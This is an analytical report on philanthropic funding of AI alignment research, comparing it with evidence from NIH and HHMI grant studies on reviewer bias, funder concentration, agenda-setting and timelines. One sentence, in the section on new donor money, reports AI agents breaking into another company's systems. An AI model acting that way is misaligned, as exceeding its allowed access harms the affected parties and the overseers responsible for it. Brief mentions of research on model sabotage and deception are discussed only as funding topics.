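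A lack of shared standards might even weaken some of the penalties. In a field of small schools, nearly every proposal is unusual, so being unusual may be less of a disadvantage. A funder who believes that nobody has the right approach yet may also look for unusual proposals. We can't tell from the NIH data which of these effects would be larger, because the data include no grants from a field without a paradigm.

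How a panel combines its scores matters more when reviewers belong to different schools of thought. Suppose three reviewers score two proposals out of ten. The first gets 6 from all three, and the second gets 9 from a reviewer who shares its assumptions and 4 and 3 from two who don't. The first has the higher average, 6 to 5.3, but a rule that funds the proposal with the highest single score would choose the second. Azoulay and Greenblatt suggest that funders who want riskier research should rely more on strong support from individual reviewers and less on consensus. In alignment, this would also prevent any school from vetoing the others' proposals.

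Jha and colleagues make a related recommendation, that the conferences where alignment researchers publish use separate groups of reviewers for the different meanings of alignment. Reviewers would then at least understand what a project is trying to do. But they might never ask whether their whole approach is mistaken, which is often the most important question in a field without a paradigm. A funder could use specialists to judge whether a project is competent and one or two outsiders to ask what it would prove if it succeeded.

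### Which kinds of research suit which kinds of funding

Research varies a great deal within both biomedicine and alignment. In *Beyond breakthrough research*, Laudel and Gläser (2014) studied ERC-funded projects to identify which features of the research made particular grant conditions necessary. If researchers don't know whether an approach can work, or how long it will take to find out, they need time and permission to change their plans. Laudel and Gläser conclude that ordinary project grants suit some important research poorly. Their analysis is exploratory and doesn't measure how much better the work would go under other grant conditions.

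Their approach suggests that an alignment funder should start with what the work needs. A mathematician trying to define what it means for a system to have goals may need several years of salary and almost no equipment. A team testing training methods needs a lot of computing power but may know within months whether to continue. A standard three-year grant would be easy to administer but would probably suit neither of them.

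A theory from the 1970s makes a similar point about targeted calls. Gernot Böhme, Wolfgang van den Daele and Wolfgang Krohn, who worked at a Max Planck Institute in Starnberg, near Munich, asked when outside goals can steer a science. In *Finalization in Science* (1976) they built on Kuhn and divided a science's development into three phases:

- In the exploratory phase, no theory tells researchers what to study next. Outsiders can influence the choice of problems, but researchers work largely by trial and error.
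- In the paradigmatic phase, a theory determines which problems matter, and outside goals mostly get in the way of completing it.
- Once the theory is mature, researchers can extend it towards practical goals that society chooses. The three authors called this "finalization". In fluid dynamics, for example, the basic equations were long established, and the needs of engineers helped determine which special theories people developed from them.

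If alignment is in the exploratory phase, it has no successful theory for a funder to disrupt by naming topics, which is a point in favour of targeted calls. But the funder can't expect the results to build on each other as applied work on a mature theory does, and the problems it names may be badly posed. Many funders choose problems because people can make progress on them, but that doesn't guarantee they are the right problems.

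The thesis was controversial in West Germany, where critics saw it as a threat to scientists' freedom. It also rests on a small number of historical cases, and fields don't pass neatly from one phase to the next. Alignment research may be in two phases at once, since researchers have well-developed methods for training and testing language models but barely any theory of what makes an AI system safe.

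A call for proposals on better ways to detect sabotage by today's models could therefore work much like an NIH call, with reviewers who can compare proposals and grantees who can tell whether they have succeeded. A call for a theory of how to align superintelligence is different because a large part of the research is working out which problems the theory should solve. A funder of that research might do better to name the general goal, fund people with incompatible ideas about it, and pay some of them to criticise the others' work.

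## A small field whose funders know their grantees

A funder who wants to pay researchers to criticise one another's work has to know who disagrees with whom. Alignment funders usually do, because the field is small and a few organisations supply most of its philanthropic money. Their familiarity with researchers matters when applying two biomedical findings to alignment, one on how well reviewers choose when they already know an applicant's work and the other on how little difference winning a grant seems to make.

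### Who has the money

*AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from 2026, estimates what eleven philanthropic funders give.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money and decisions come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400m | $1bn | Staff find most grantees themselves; Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz provide most of the money |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | Staff advise wealthy donors |
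| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | A nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI; an OpenAI co-founder leads the team |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | Part-time recommenders help allocate Jaan Tallinn's money |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Staff find most grantees themselves |
| Six others | $29m | About $50m | Varies |

Coefficient supplied about 72% of the total in 2025 and expects to supply about 56% in 2026. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of each funder's share. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated, about 1.8 for 2025 and 2.7 for 2026.

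These rough estimates cover all of AI safety, including policy work, count some money twice, and leave out government funding and the companies' own research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published soon after Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient, counted just over $205 million from the funder since January 2024. That is about half the bulletin's estimate for 2025 alone, perhaps because the two include different programmes. On either figure, Coefficient is by far the largest philanthropic funder.

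Coefficient and Macroscopic find most of their grantees through their own research, and Macroscopic doesn't respond to most proposals. A researcher their staff have never heard of may therefore miss out on funding without receiving a rejection.

### The ties, the complaints and the replies

Transformer, a publication about AI, describes a community in which funders, researchers and company staff are often friends, former colleagues or couples. Its examples include METR, an evaluation group that has hired people from Coefficient and Longview. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI employee, founded that centre, and he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient.

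People also move from funders to companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that after almost seven years at the funder, he was joining Anthropic to help design its model's character.

Transformer argues that such closeness can lead people to mistake groupthink for truth, and that it at least creates the appearance of conflicts of interest. It doesn't allege that any of these ties changed a grant, and its sources generally thought people handled the tensions in good faith. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its own main funder.

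A more detailed complaint came in 2025 from the head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that five large AI safety funders had turned down. He said the funders chose by intuition, without scoring applications against written standards, and gave him few reasons for their rejections. He also looked through the careers of their grantmaking staff and found almost nobody who had made grants outside effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and that gave rise to much of AI safety funding. In his previous work on grants for homelessness services, judges had awarded points for specific results, such as whether a programme had provided as many apartments as it promised.

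A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, replied that they doubted any well-functioning fund had formal criteria, and that their own fund deliberately used people with different principles. Another grantmaker feared that applicants would try to inflate their numbers, for example by booking pointless meetings with congressional staff. Open Philanthropy had published criteria, including track record and cost-effectiveness, but it considered them together instead of adding up points.

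The critic was a disappointed applicant, and his group did political advocacy, so his experience is only indirect evidence about grants for alignment research. Counting apartments is also much easier than scoring a theory of how to align superintelligence. Still, a funder could ask its staff to write down their reasons and disclose their ties before each decision, which would take little effort and make mistakes easier to find.

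The best defence of relying on acquaintances is that they take less effort to judge. Alex Altair, who recently recruited researchers to a new team, told Transformer that he has to vet a stranger from scratch, whereas someone he knows is "just so much easier". He may also judge people he knows more accurately. The critics and the funders could both be right, because knowing an applicant can give a funder both better information and a reason to be generous.

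### How Li separated knowledge from favour

The economist Danielle Li measured both effects at NIH. The details here come from her 2013 draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, which links almost 100,000 grant applications to the committees that reviewed them.

NIH bars an applicant's co-authors, advisers, students and colleagues from discussing the application or voting on it. Li therefore studied a weaker tie, whether a reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Reviewers are more likely to cite good scientists, so comparing cited applicants with uncited ones would not separate the effect of the tie from the effect of talent.

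Li got around this by using the difference in influence between permanent and temporary members of NIH's committees. Permanent members serve for four years and typically assess eight to ten applications per meeting, while temporary members assess one or two. The two groups have similar scientific records. She compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers in total, but by different numbers of permanent members.

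She also needed to know how good the rejected proposals were. NIH applicants have often nearly finished the research they propose, and many publish it even if they don't get the grant. Li looked for papers on the proposal's topic that the applicant published within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have had much effect. She used the citations to those papers as her measure of quality. Her main equation is, in simplified form:

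chance of funding = a₁P + a₂(Q × R) + a₃Q + controls

Here P is the number of permanent reviewers who had cited the applicant, R is 1 if P is at least 1 and 0 otherwise, and Q is quality. The controls include the total number of reviewers who had cited the applicant. The coefficient a₁ measures favour, which is the increase in the chance of funding regardless of quality. The coefficient a₂ measures knowledge, which is how much more closely the decision follows quality when an influential reviewer knows the work.

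| What Li estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Effect of one more permanent reviewer who had cited the applicant | 0.7 points on an average success rate of 21.4%, or 3.1% |
| Part of that effect due to favour | 0.5 points, or 2.3% |
| Gain from 100 extra citations, if no permanent reviewer had cited the applicant | 0.67 points |
| Gain from 100 extra citations, if at least one had | 1.09 points |
| Effect on the funded research if committees had ignored these ties | 2–3% fewer citations and publications |

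Favouritism helped an applicant about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality. But committees also responded over 50% more strongly to quality when a permanent member knew the applicant's work, and on balance the benefit of that knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from favouritism. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2017), the published version, concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. NIH reviewers already scored every application on five written criteria, and this didn't prevent the favouritism.

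Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers gave harsher scores to proposals close to their own expertise, which seems to conflict with Li's finding. But they measured how close the subjects were, whereas Li measured whether the reviewer had used the applicant's work. A reviewer might favor people whose results are useful and still be hard on proposals whose faults are easy to see. Either way, it would be unwise to assume closeness always helps an applicant.

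Li's result supports keeping reviewers who know the research. It isn't evidence for letting an applicant's friend or former colleague decide, because NIH had already excluded many such people. Critics of alignment funding mostly worry about ties that NIH's rules remove or citations don't measure.

Copying NIH's rules would be hard in a small field. If each person in a specialty of 40 has worked with 15 of the others, and a funder picks three reviewers at random, there is only a 22% chance that none of them has worked with the applicant. The funder could look for reviewers in neighbouring fields, but they would lack some of the knowledge that made Li's reviewers useful.

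### When one person decides

Li's theoretical model helps show what a committee adds. A reviewer advises a committee about an application close to the reviewer's own work, and gains a private benefit B if the committee funds it. The committee could instead spend the money on something worth U. The reviewer recommends every application with an expected quality above U − B. The committee knows about the reviewer's tie to the application, so it follows the advice only if the recommended applications are worth at least U on average.

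Suppose the reviewer's estimates of quality are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and U is 6. If B is 2, the reviewer recommends every application above 4. These average 7, so the committee follows the advice, although some of the applications it funds are worth less than 6. If B is 5, the reviewer recommends every application above 1. These average 5.5, which is below U, so the committee ignores the advice. A programme officer with the same bias and sole authority would fund every application above 1.

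In this model, committees prevent severe favouritism but allow moderate favouritism. They also block a reviewer who is right but whom nobody trusts, which is one reason to let individuals back unusual ideas. Few officers can fund whatever they like, since colleagues can object and donors can refuse to pay. But Open Philanthropy's AI staff often disagreed about which grants were good enough, and they never decided by majority vote.

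A second difference is how widely a mistake spreads. Li found that committees varied greatly in how well they recognised quality. In the median committee, an application one standard deviation better had a 6.3% higher chance of funding. At the 75th percentile it was 13.3%, while in the worst quarter to third of committees, better applications did worse. The committees averaged 30 reviewers per meeting, and individual officers probably vary more.

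NIH has about 180 standing committees, so one bad committee affects only a small part of biomedicine. Coefficient has the equivalent of about 70 full-time staff for all its AI safety grants, including a share of its operations and communications staff. One officer with poor judgement could affect a whole branch of alignment research.

### When nearly everyone is an acquaintance

Favouritism changes how applicants rank only when the funder favours some more than others, for example because some are closer friends or one is a stranger. In a field where most applicants know the funder, favouritism could therefore do less harm among insiders than it does at NIH, but the field could be much harder for outsiders to enter.

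Strangers can lose out even if the funder has no favourites, because a sensible funder who knows little about an applicant will estimate that they are close to average. For example, acquaintances and strangers might be equally good applicants, with quality in each group following a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The funder's information might explain 80% of the variation in quality among acquaintances but only 30% among strangers. If the funder then supports everyone with an estimate above 7, about 13% of the acquaintances will get money but only 3% of the strangers.

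The lower success rate for strangers in this example would look like favouritism, but it arises entirely because the funder knows less about them. A funder can learn more by interviewing unknown applicants or having someone test their work. A rule against funding friends wouldn't help strangers nobody has evaluated.

Outsiders may also stop trying. Li warned in an interview for the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) that students may never enter a field that looks like a club. She also suggested, in Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, that a researcher who expects biased reviewers may put less effort into the research and the application. Li's figure for the net benefit of expertise leaves out these losses, because her data contain only people who applied.

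Her study would be hard to repeat on alignment funders for a similar reason. She compared applicants who had different ties to equally qualified reviewers. If almost everyone in a funder's records is an acquaintance, and the few strangers are mostly newcomers, an economist can't easily separate the effect of the tie from the effect of the applicant's experience.

### What happens to people who are turned down

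The value of a grant depends on what the applicant would have done without it. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) compared R01 applicants on either side of the funding line and found that winning added only about one publication over the next five years. Li gives the figure as 0.85 papers, on an average of 14.5, an increase of about 6%. This estimate applies to borderline applicants, and the method provides little evidence about the best proposals.

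A plausible explanation is that many rejected applicants found other money. If q is the chance that they find as much elsewhere, the average difference between winners and losers is:

(1 − q) × (papers with funding − papers without it)

Suppose every applicant for a grant would write 15 papers with funding and 5 without. If 90% of the losers find other money, the winners will average only one more paper than the losers. If 30% do, the difference will be seven papers. In both cases, funding adds ten papers for each scientist who receives it. And when a loser finds another grant, someone else may miss out on that grant, so a small difference between winners and losers doesn't show that research funding as a whole achieves little.

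In alignment, q may be low for researchers who want to work independently. The number of funders isn't a reliable guide to q, because funders may share advisers and opinions. If four funders each have a 50% chance of supporting a project, the chance that all four refuse is about 6% if they judge it independently, but 50% if they all follow the same adviser.

The Center for AI Policy ceased operations after five funders declined to support it and it could no longer pay its staff. The funders may have been right about its prospects, and five refusals would be good evidence of that if each funder had reached its view separately. But if they had relied on the same few people's opinions, the later refusals would add little evidence beyond the first.

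Researchers usually have more options than advocacy groups. Someone who has trained language models may be able to join an AI company, and could publish as many papers there as on a grant. In that case the grant would mainly affect what the person is free to work on and say. Transformer quotes a former OpenAI employee who said that communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications, and that people avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. A study that counted papers, as Jacob and Lefgren's did, would miss this difference in freedom. Without a grant, a theorist whose work no company wants may have to change careers.

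### Whether new money has changed this

Some well-known organisations can now turn to other funders if one rejects them. The research group FAR.AI received commitments of more than $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its backers include Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Fund, which an industry body supports. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported 89 organisations that year, with about 86% of its roughly $34 million going to AI.

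Public money has helped a little too. The Alignment Project's open competition gave people whom the philanthropies didn't know a chance at funding. But its fund is less than 4% of what Coefficient alone expects to spend on AI safety in 2026, and a similar programme is unlikely this year.

Individuals have gained less than organisations. Coefficient's listed grants for 2025 averaged about $1.8 million, while Manifund's averaged about $26,000. Manifund, where individual grantmakers decide independently, and BlueDot Impact, which funds new projects and individuals, together expect to give about $10 million in 2026, less than 1% of the bulletin's total. The Long-Term Future Fund, historically an important source of grants for individuals, is changing its leadership and warns of delays. Coefficient offers money to people changing careers, but that doesn't help someone it has turned down.

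Much larger sums may be coming from AI companies' shareholders. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price when the company went public in November, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The donors haven't said how much will go to alignment, and many charities are hoping for some of the money.

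This could multiply the number of funders without making them very independent. Many of the new donors will have worked together, and their wealth will depend on the same industry. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that outside scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Her example is Redwood Research, which has a $36 million grant from Coefficient and helped investigate OpenAI after its AI agents broke into another company's systems. Coefficient's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if OpenAI and Anthropic both go public.

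Stan doesn't show that rising share prices have softened anyone's criticism. The financial risk is easier to establish, because a fall in AI shares could make many donors cut their giving at once. If one donor then turned down a researcher, the researcher would have trouble finding another donor.

### Which NIH findings apply

Li's trade-off between knowledge and favouritism should hold in alignment, because people learn about one another's abilities by working together and tend to like the work they know. But her estimate of how the two balance is a poor guide to a single officer choosing among friends. At NIH, the benefit of knowledge was only slightly larger than the harm from favouritism, even though NIH had excluded reviewers with the closest ties and a committee voted on the result. Somewhat stronger favouritism could turn that small gain into a loss.

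An alignment funder can keep most of the benefit of personal knowledge by asking the person who knows an applicant best to write an assessment, and leaving the decision to someone with no personal tie to the applicant. The assessor should say which claims come from direct experience, so that the decision-maker can check them. For an unknown applicant, the funder would have to pay someone to gather comparable information.

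Jacob and Lefgren's result may apply to an established alignment group with several backers, or to an engineer whom companies want to hire. It probably understates how much a grant helps an independent theorist with only one likely funder. Wrongly rejecting that theorist would harm the field more than wrongly rejecting someone who will soon find other money, so a funder should review such applications again before rejecting them.

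## Research agendas shaped by funders

A researcher with only one likely funder has a reason to propose work that the funder will like. This complicates comparisons between directed and investigator-initiated funding, which assume that researchers have their own agendas. If researchers learned the field in programmes that the funder pays for, and write proposals with its preferences in mind, the proposals submitted to an open call may reflect the funder's own priorities.

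### How open and targeted calls converge

Suppose a targeted call brings in proposals only on the funder's priority topics. Let *r* be the share of researchers who would choose those topics anyway, and *a* the share of the others who switch to them in an open call because they think it will help them win. The share of open-call proposals on other topics is then

(1 − *r*)(1 − *a*)

If *r* is 20% and nobody adapts, the two calls differ in topic for 80% of proposals. If three-quarters of the others adapt, the calls differ for 20%. When projects on other topics are worth 10% more on average than projects on the funder's priorities, an economist comparing the two calls would find that the open call did 8% better in the first case and 2% better in the second.

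The 2% would be an accurate estimate of what the funder would gain by opening up its calls. But it would not show that researchers' own choices are hardly better than the funder's, because the funder's preferences determined most of the topics in both calls.

NIH scientists evidently cared about their agendas, since it took a fourfold increase in expected funding to make up for even a modest change of topic. Nobody seems to have measured *r* or *a* in alignment, but grantmakers' accounts of their own work show how a funder can influence agendas through selection (people who share the funder's view get paid and stay), anticipation (applicants adapt their proposals) and instruction (grantmakers suggest what to work on).

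### Selection

Funders can change a field's agenda by choosing whom to fund, even if no one changes their mind or writes an insincere proposal. If a funder thinks one line of work is more promising, people who already do that work will get more of the grants, hire more assistants and train more newcomers.

Jake Mendel makes grants for technical AI safety at Coefficient Giving. When he wrote *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025), Coefficient had only three grant investigators in that area and expected to give over $140 million in 2025. Mendel describes seeing people give conference talks who would not have been in the room without his grant. A colleague commented that many of the researchers he had funded would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the 2017 case studies of young fields, also works at Coefficient.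 In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Muehlhauser writes that when Coefficient renews grants, it concentrates on rapidly expanding the groups it thinks have performed best.

These accounts are good evidence that Coefficient affects who works in the field, but weaker evidence that it has led the field to adopt its views, because they don't cover what the people it turned down believed or where they went. Mendel and Muehlhauser were also trying to recruit more grantmakers, which gave them a reason to emphasise how much one grantmaker can achieve.

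### Wentworth's argument about easy problems

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that funders reward visible progress and so move the field towards easy problems. He compares alignment researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. On this view, a funder can shape the agenda through how it recognises success, even if it has no opinion about topics.

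In an invented example, 50 researchers work on easy problems and 50 on hard ones. At each renewal, half of those on easy problems have results, compared with a fifth of those on hard problems, and the funder renews only people with results. After one round, 25 people remain on easy problems and 10 on hard ones, so the share working on easy problems has risen from 50% to 71%. After two rounds it is about 86%. This happens even though everyone chose their own topic, and the funder may believe that it backed the best people.

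A funder could reply that visible progress is often real progress. Some researchers working on hard problems have no results because they are making no progress, and a funder who ignored results would keep paying them. Work on easy problems can also help with hard ones. For example, a method for detecting lies in today's models might help researchers understand how a more capable model could hide a lie. Wentworth's argument is strongest when work on the easy problem doesn't help with the hard one and the funder can't tell.

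Mendel explains the gaps in Coefficient's funding differently. He calls its strategy for technical grants underdeveloped, and says that when it neglects something, it is often because its staff lack the time to think about it or the expertise to tell good proposals from bad. His own background was in what he calls "wacky theory math ideas". His colleague thinks that without him Coefficient would have made fewer and less useful grants in theory and interpretability, partly because he can defend them to others. If that is right, a funder can correct some of the drift by hiring people who can recognise progress on harder problems.

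A critic of Coefficient partly agreed in a reply to Mendel. After three calls with its staff, the critic concluded that the organisation could fund work on the hard parts of alignment, but that most of its grantmakers didn't understand them well enough. The critic thought conversations rarely fix this because most people who talk to the staff want money for something specific. The critic also admitted that many people who understand the hard problems are bad at stating the case for mainstream experiments in terms its supporters would accept, and so probably frustrate the grantmakers. One suggested remedy was to give experienced researchers money to distribute without asking them to leave research.

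The two explanations can both be true. Even an expert grantmaker has to decide what to do about a theorist who has found nothing after three years. The pressure also comes from employers and conference reviewers, who like results they can see.

### Anticipation

Funders sometimes want applicants to infer their preferences from the grants they make. The Long-Term Future Fund said that one purpose of its small grant to Ought, a nonprofit that tried to apply alignment ideas to real products, was to signal what kind of group it expected to support later (*Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions*, 2019). A published grant like this can change what other people propose, even without a targeted call for proposals.

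Targeted calls can also influence people who never apply to them. One reader told Mendel that they used his funder's 2025 list of research areas when helping people move into the field, to prompt ideas about which experiments to run or which skills to learn. If a newcomer later enters an open competition with one of those experiments, the topic will count as the newcomer's own choice, even if the list prompted the idea.

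*What's wrong with grantmaking?* reports, based on conversations with grantmakers, that major funders don't seem to judge proposals against an explicit, written strategy. This makes it harder for applicants to anticipate what funders want. They must infer it from past grants and private conversations, which favours people who already know the staff.

There is also some evidence that applicants anticipate funders' wishes less than critics fear. Muehlhauser (2025) writes in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that funders do not receive promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support, which would be surprising if applicants simply proposed whatever funders wanted. But his examples include policy work in neglected countries, which needs someone to build an organisation. Researchers can change the topic of an experiment much more easily, so they may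 anticipate funders' wishes more than founders do.

### Instruction

Alignment grantmakers are open about suggesting what researchers should do. Mendel says "[we] don't just evaluate proposals; we elicit them". He spends most of his time trying to get better proposals by writing calls for them, pitching research agendas to promising researchers and steering applicants towards more ambitious or better-targeted plans.

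Jason Gross asked Mendel for $10,000 of computing power for an experiment. Mendel encouraged him to think bigger, and after several conversations gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to start something ambitious in formal software verification, which means proving mathematically that a program behaves as it should. They later founded a company, Theorem, and say they would probably not have aimed so high without the grant. Mendel takes credit for the scale of the plan but not its subject. Still, an economist would struggle to classify this grant as either directed or investigator-initiated.

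Coefficient is moving further in this direction. Muehlhauser says that as its staff have come to expect powerful AI sooner, they have put more effort into identifying gaps, finding people to fill them and helping those people start. This takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications, and Coefficient closed one of its open calls to free up staff. A colleague added that Coefficient also gives advice when it renews grants, including on strategy, hiring and particular decisions.

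Future researchers may learn this approach in training. MATS's *Coefficient Giving* describes a placement in which the training programme's fellows work as junior grantmakers under Coefficient's staff. They may pitch neglected work to potential grantees or draft part of a future call for proposals.

Advice can improve a project, and a researcher who takes good advice is still exercising judgement. But HHMI's finding concerns people who chose their own direction. A long grant for a project that a grantmaker suggested might turn out quite differently, particularly if the researcher was never fully convinced by the idea.

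### Biomedical researchers also write for their funders

NIH-funded scientists face these pressures too. In April 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen, the technology entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu set up Fast Grants, an emergency fund for COVID-19 research. They had found leading virologists waiting to hear whether they could spend their existing grants on the pandemic. Fast Grants promised decisions within 48 hours and let scientists redirect its money to any plausible COVID-19 research.

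Collison, Cowen and Hsu surveyed the scientists they had funded and reported the results in Future (2021). Of those who answered, 78% said they would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints. 81% said their research would become more ambitious, 62% said they would work outside their usual field, and 44% said they would pursue more hypotheses that others consider unlikely.

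The survey was small and far from representative. *COVID 'Fast Grants' sped up pandemic science* (2021) reports that 81 people answered this question, while the fund had made over 260 grants. All the respondents had received money from the people asking, who were openly critical of NIH. Respondents could also say they would be more ambitious without having to act on it.

The survey asked about "unconstrained, permanent funding", which would free scientists both from a funder's conditions and from the fear of losing their laboratories. It doesn't show how much they would change their research agendas if they gained only one of these freedoms.

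Other work makes it more plausible that biomedical scientists adapt. Azoulay and Greenblatt point out that scientists who believe panels punish risk will propose safer projects, even if they are wrong about the panels. Competition for money also encourages scientists to propose work that produces results quickly. In the hypothetical-grant experiment, Myers and Tham found that longer grants and larger grants each made professors less concerned with speed, which suggests that much of the rush in science comes from competition for resources.

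But scientists who submit safe proposals may still do risky research. Asparouhova reports Alexey Guzey's finding that some life scientists apply with "boring" ideas and spend part of the money on experimental ones. Azoulay and Greenblatt similarly note that scientists may save risky projects for other funders. Proposals could therefore look much more alike than the research that follows. Alignment researchers probably have less room to pursue risky ideas outside their proposals if they have a single grant and talk often with the person who awarded it.

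The two fields differ in degree. NIH applicants write mainly for panels of other scientists, which pushes them towards caution and familiar subjects more than towards topics the agency has listed. In alignment, the same few people may write the targeted calls, judge the unsolicited proposals and advise the applicants, so open and targeted funding are more likely to produce research on similar topics.

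### Measuring the funder's influence

A funder could measure how closely proposals match its published priorities before and after it issues a call, using a text comparison like the one Myers used for NIH. The comparison should include proposals from outside the call, to test whether open applications change too. Following individual applicants would also help separate selection from the other routes.

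For example, suppose that 40 of 100 open applications match the priorities before the call and 60 of 100 match afterwards. If 80 people applied both times, the figures might break down like this:

| Applicants | Matching before | Matching after |
|---|---|---|
| 80 who applied both times | 32 | 40 |
| 20 who applied only before | 8 | – |
| 20 who applied only after | – | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 60 |

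Eight of the 20 extra matches come from people who changed what they proposed, and 12 come from changes in who applied. Comparing each applicant's first draft with the version they submitted after talking to a grantmaker would give some idea of how many of the changes to proposals were due to the grantmaker's instructions.

Text comparisons would miss priorities that a funder never wrote down, and relabelled projects would again be a problem. Reading a sample of the proposals alongside the applicants' earlier work would catch some of these errors.

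### Agreement without influence

Even a large rise in agreement may not be caused by the funder. If a new model starts deceiving its testers, both researchers and funders will sensibly want more work on deception. Researchers also persuade funders. Mendel was a researcher at Apollo, an AI safety group, before he became a grantmaker, and he spends much of his time talking to leading researchers and reading papers. According to MATS, writing part of a call usually requires a long literature review and consulting many outsiders. A call may therefore list topics that researchers had already convinced the funder to care about.

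These explanations lead to different predictions about people who don't need the funder's money, such as tenured professors with other grants, and about what happens when a funder drops a topic for reasons unrelated to the research, such as a staff shortage.

| Why funder and researchers agree | Researchers who don't need the funder's money | If the funder drops the topic for unrelated reasons |
|---|---|---|
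| Both respond to the same evidence | Take up the topic at about the same time | Researchers keep proposing it |
| Researchers persuaded the funder | Often worked on it before the funder listed it | Researchers keep proposing it |
| Applicants anticipate or follow instructions | Take it up less, or not at all | The same people propose something else |
| The funder selects people who agree | Take it up less, or not at all | The same people keep proposing it, but fewer can afford to stay |

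The predictions won't hold in every case. A professor who doesn't need the money may still follow a topic because many colleagues now work on it, and a researcher may abandon a topic only because nobody else will pay for it. Timing can also mislead, because a funder may discuss a priority privately long before publishing it.

Changes in a funder's staff can also help test whether the funder influences what researchers propose. Mendel's colleague says that the proposals Coefficient received in theory and interpretability were much better because he had helped write those parts of its call. A sudden shift in the topics of proposals when a grantmaker starts work would suggest influence, since the scientific evidence about AI doesn't change on that day. But a funder might hire a specialist because interest in the subject is already growing, so it would help to compare the proposals with those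 that other funders received at the same time.

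## Fast-changing models and short timelines

A researcher can choose a good topic without pressure from a funder and still finish too late to be useful. Few biologists have to worry about this, but alignment funders do, so it is especially important to them that the investigators in the HHMI study took years to outperform the comparison group.

### How long the HHMI gains took to appear

Azoulay and colleagues plotted the investigators' yearly output against that of the weighted comparison group. The two groups' output stayed close for three years after the appointments. The comparison scientists published slightly more top-5% papers for a while, although this could be chance in so small a sample. The HHMI group began to pull ahead only four to five years after appointment, so the near doubling of papers in the most-cited 1% probably came mostly from the later years.

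A slow start fits Manso's theory, in which people who try new methods tend to do worse at first. The economists also asked eight current and former investigators how they had used their new freedom. Some had been eager to start on a new disease, a different laboratory organism or another discipline. Others waited until HHMI renewed their appointments before branching out, and others drifted into new work as their old projects opened up opportunities.

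Only some of this delay would shrink in alignment. A biologist who switches from yeast to mice needs new animals, equipment and skills, whereas someone who switches between two experiments on language models may need little more than new code. Part of the HHMI delay may also be publishing time, which matters less in alignment, where researchers often post results online as soon as they finish. But a cautious researcher who waits for a renewal will wait just as long in either field if the first term is five years. About 70% of the investigators in the study had a first term of that length. An alignment funder might shorten the wait by holding an earlier, lenient review.

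### What an early end would do to the gain

Suppose a long appointment produces one extra unit of useful research in each of years 5 to 11 (the last year the economists plotted) and nothing extra before that. Suppose also that each year there is a fixed chance *h* that the useful period ends, for instance because AI takes over the research. The expected gain is then

Σ (1 − *h*)^*t*, for *t* from 5 to 11

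Each term is the chance that the useful period lasts at least *t* years. The last column of the table shows the result if faster research makes the seven years of gains arrive three years earlier.

| Yearly chance that the period ends | Even odds that it ends within | Gain in years 5–11 | Gain in years 2–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 5% | 13.5 years | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 3.1 | 4.2 |
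| 30% | 1.9 years | 0.5 | 1.5 |

At 10% a year, the funder loses more than half the gain, and at 30%, more than nine-tenths. Quicker research cycles help most when time is short, and at 30% they triple the expected gain.

The result also depends on when research stops being useful. If AI companies need two years to put a finding into practice, the gain in years 5–11 falls from 3.1 to 2.5 at a 10% yearly chance, and from 0.5 to about 0.25 at 30%. If AI systems keep using people's discoveries, the gain is larger. If the appointment lowers output by 0.3 units in each of the first three years, as people retool, almost no net gain remains at 30%.

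On the other hand, a promise of long funding costs less if the useful period ends early, because the funder can stop paying. Over an 11-year appointment, the gain per year of funding paid falls from 0.64 units if the period never ends to 0.45 at 10% and 0.16 at 30%, which is still steep but less steep than the fall in the table. If the funder states the condition in advance, ending an appointment because AI can do the work wouldn't discourage exploration the way ending it after a failed project would.

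### Two forecasts and the advice that follows

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel mainly argues that AI has become extremely good at well-defined problems in mathematics, and that much of AI research also consists of well-defined problems. AI companies want to know whether a new training recipe works, and can often use it without understanding why it works.

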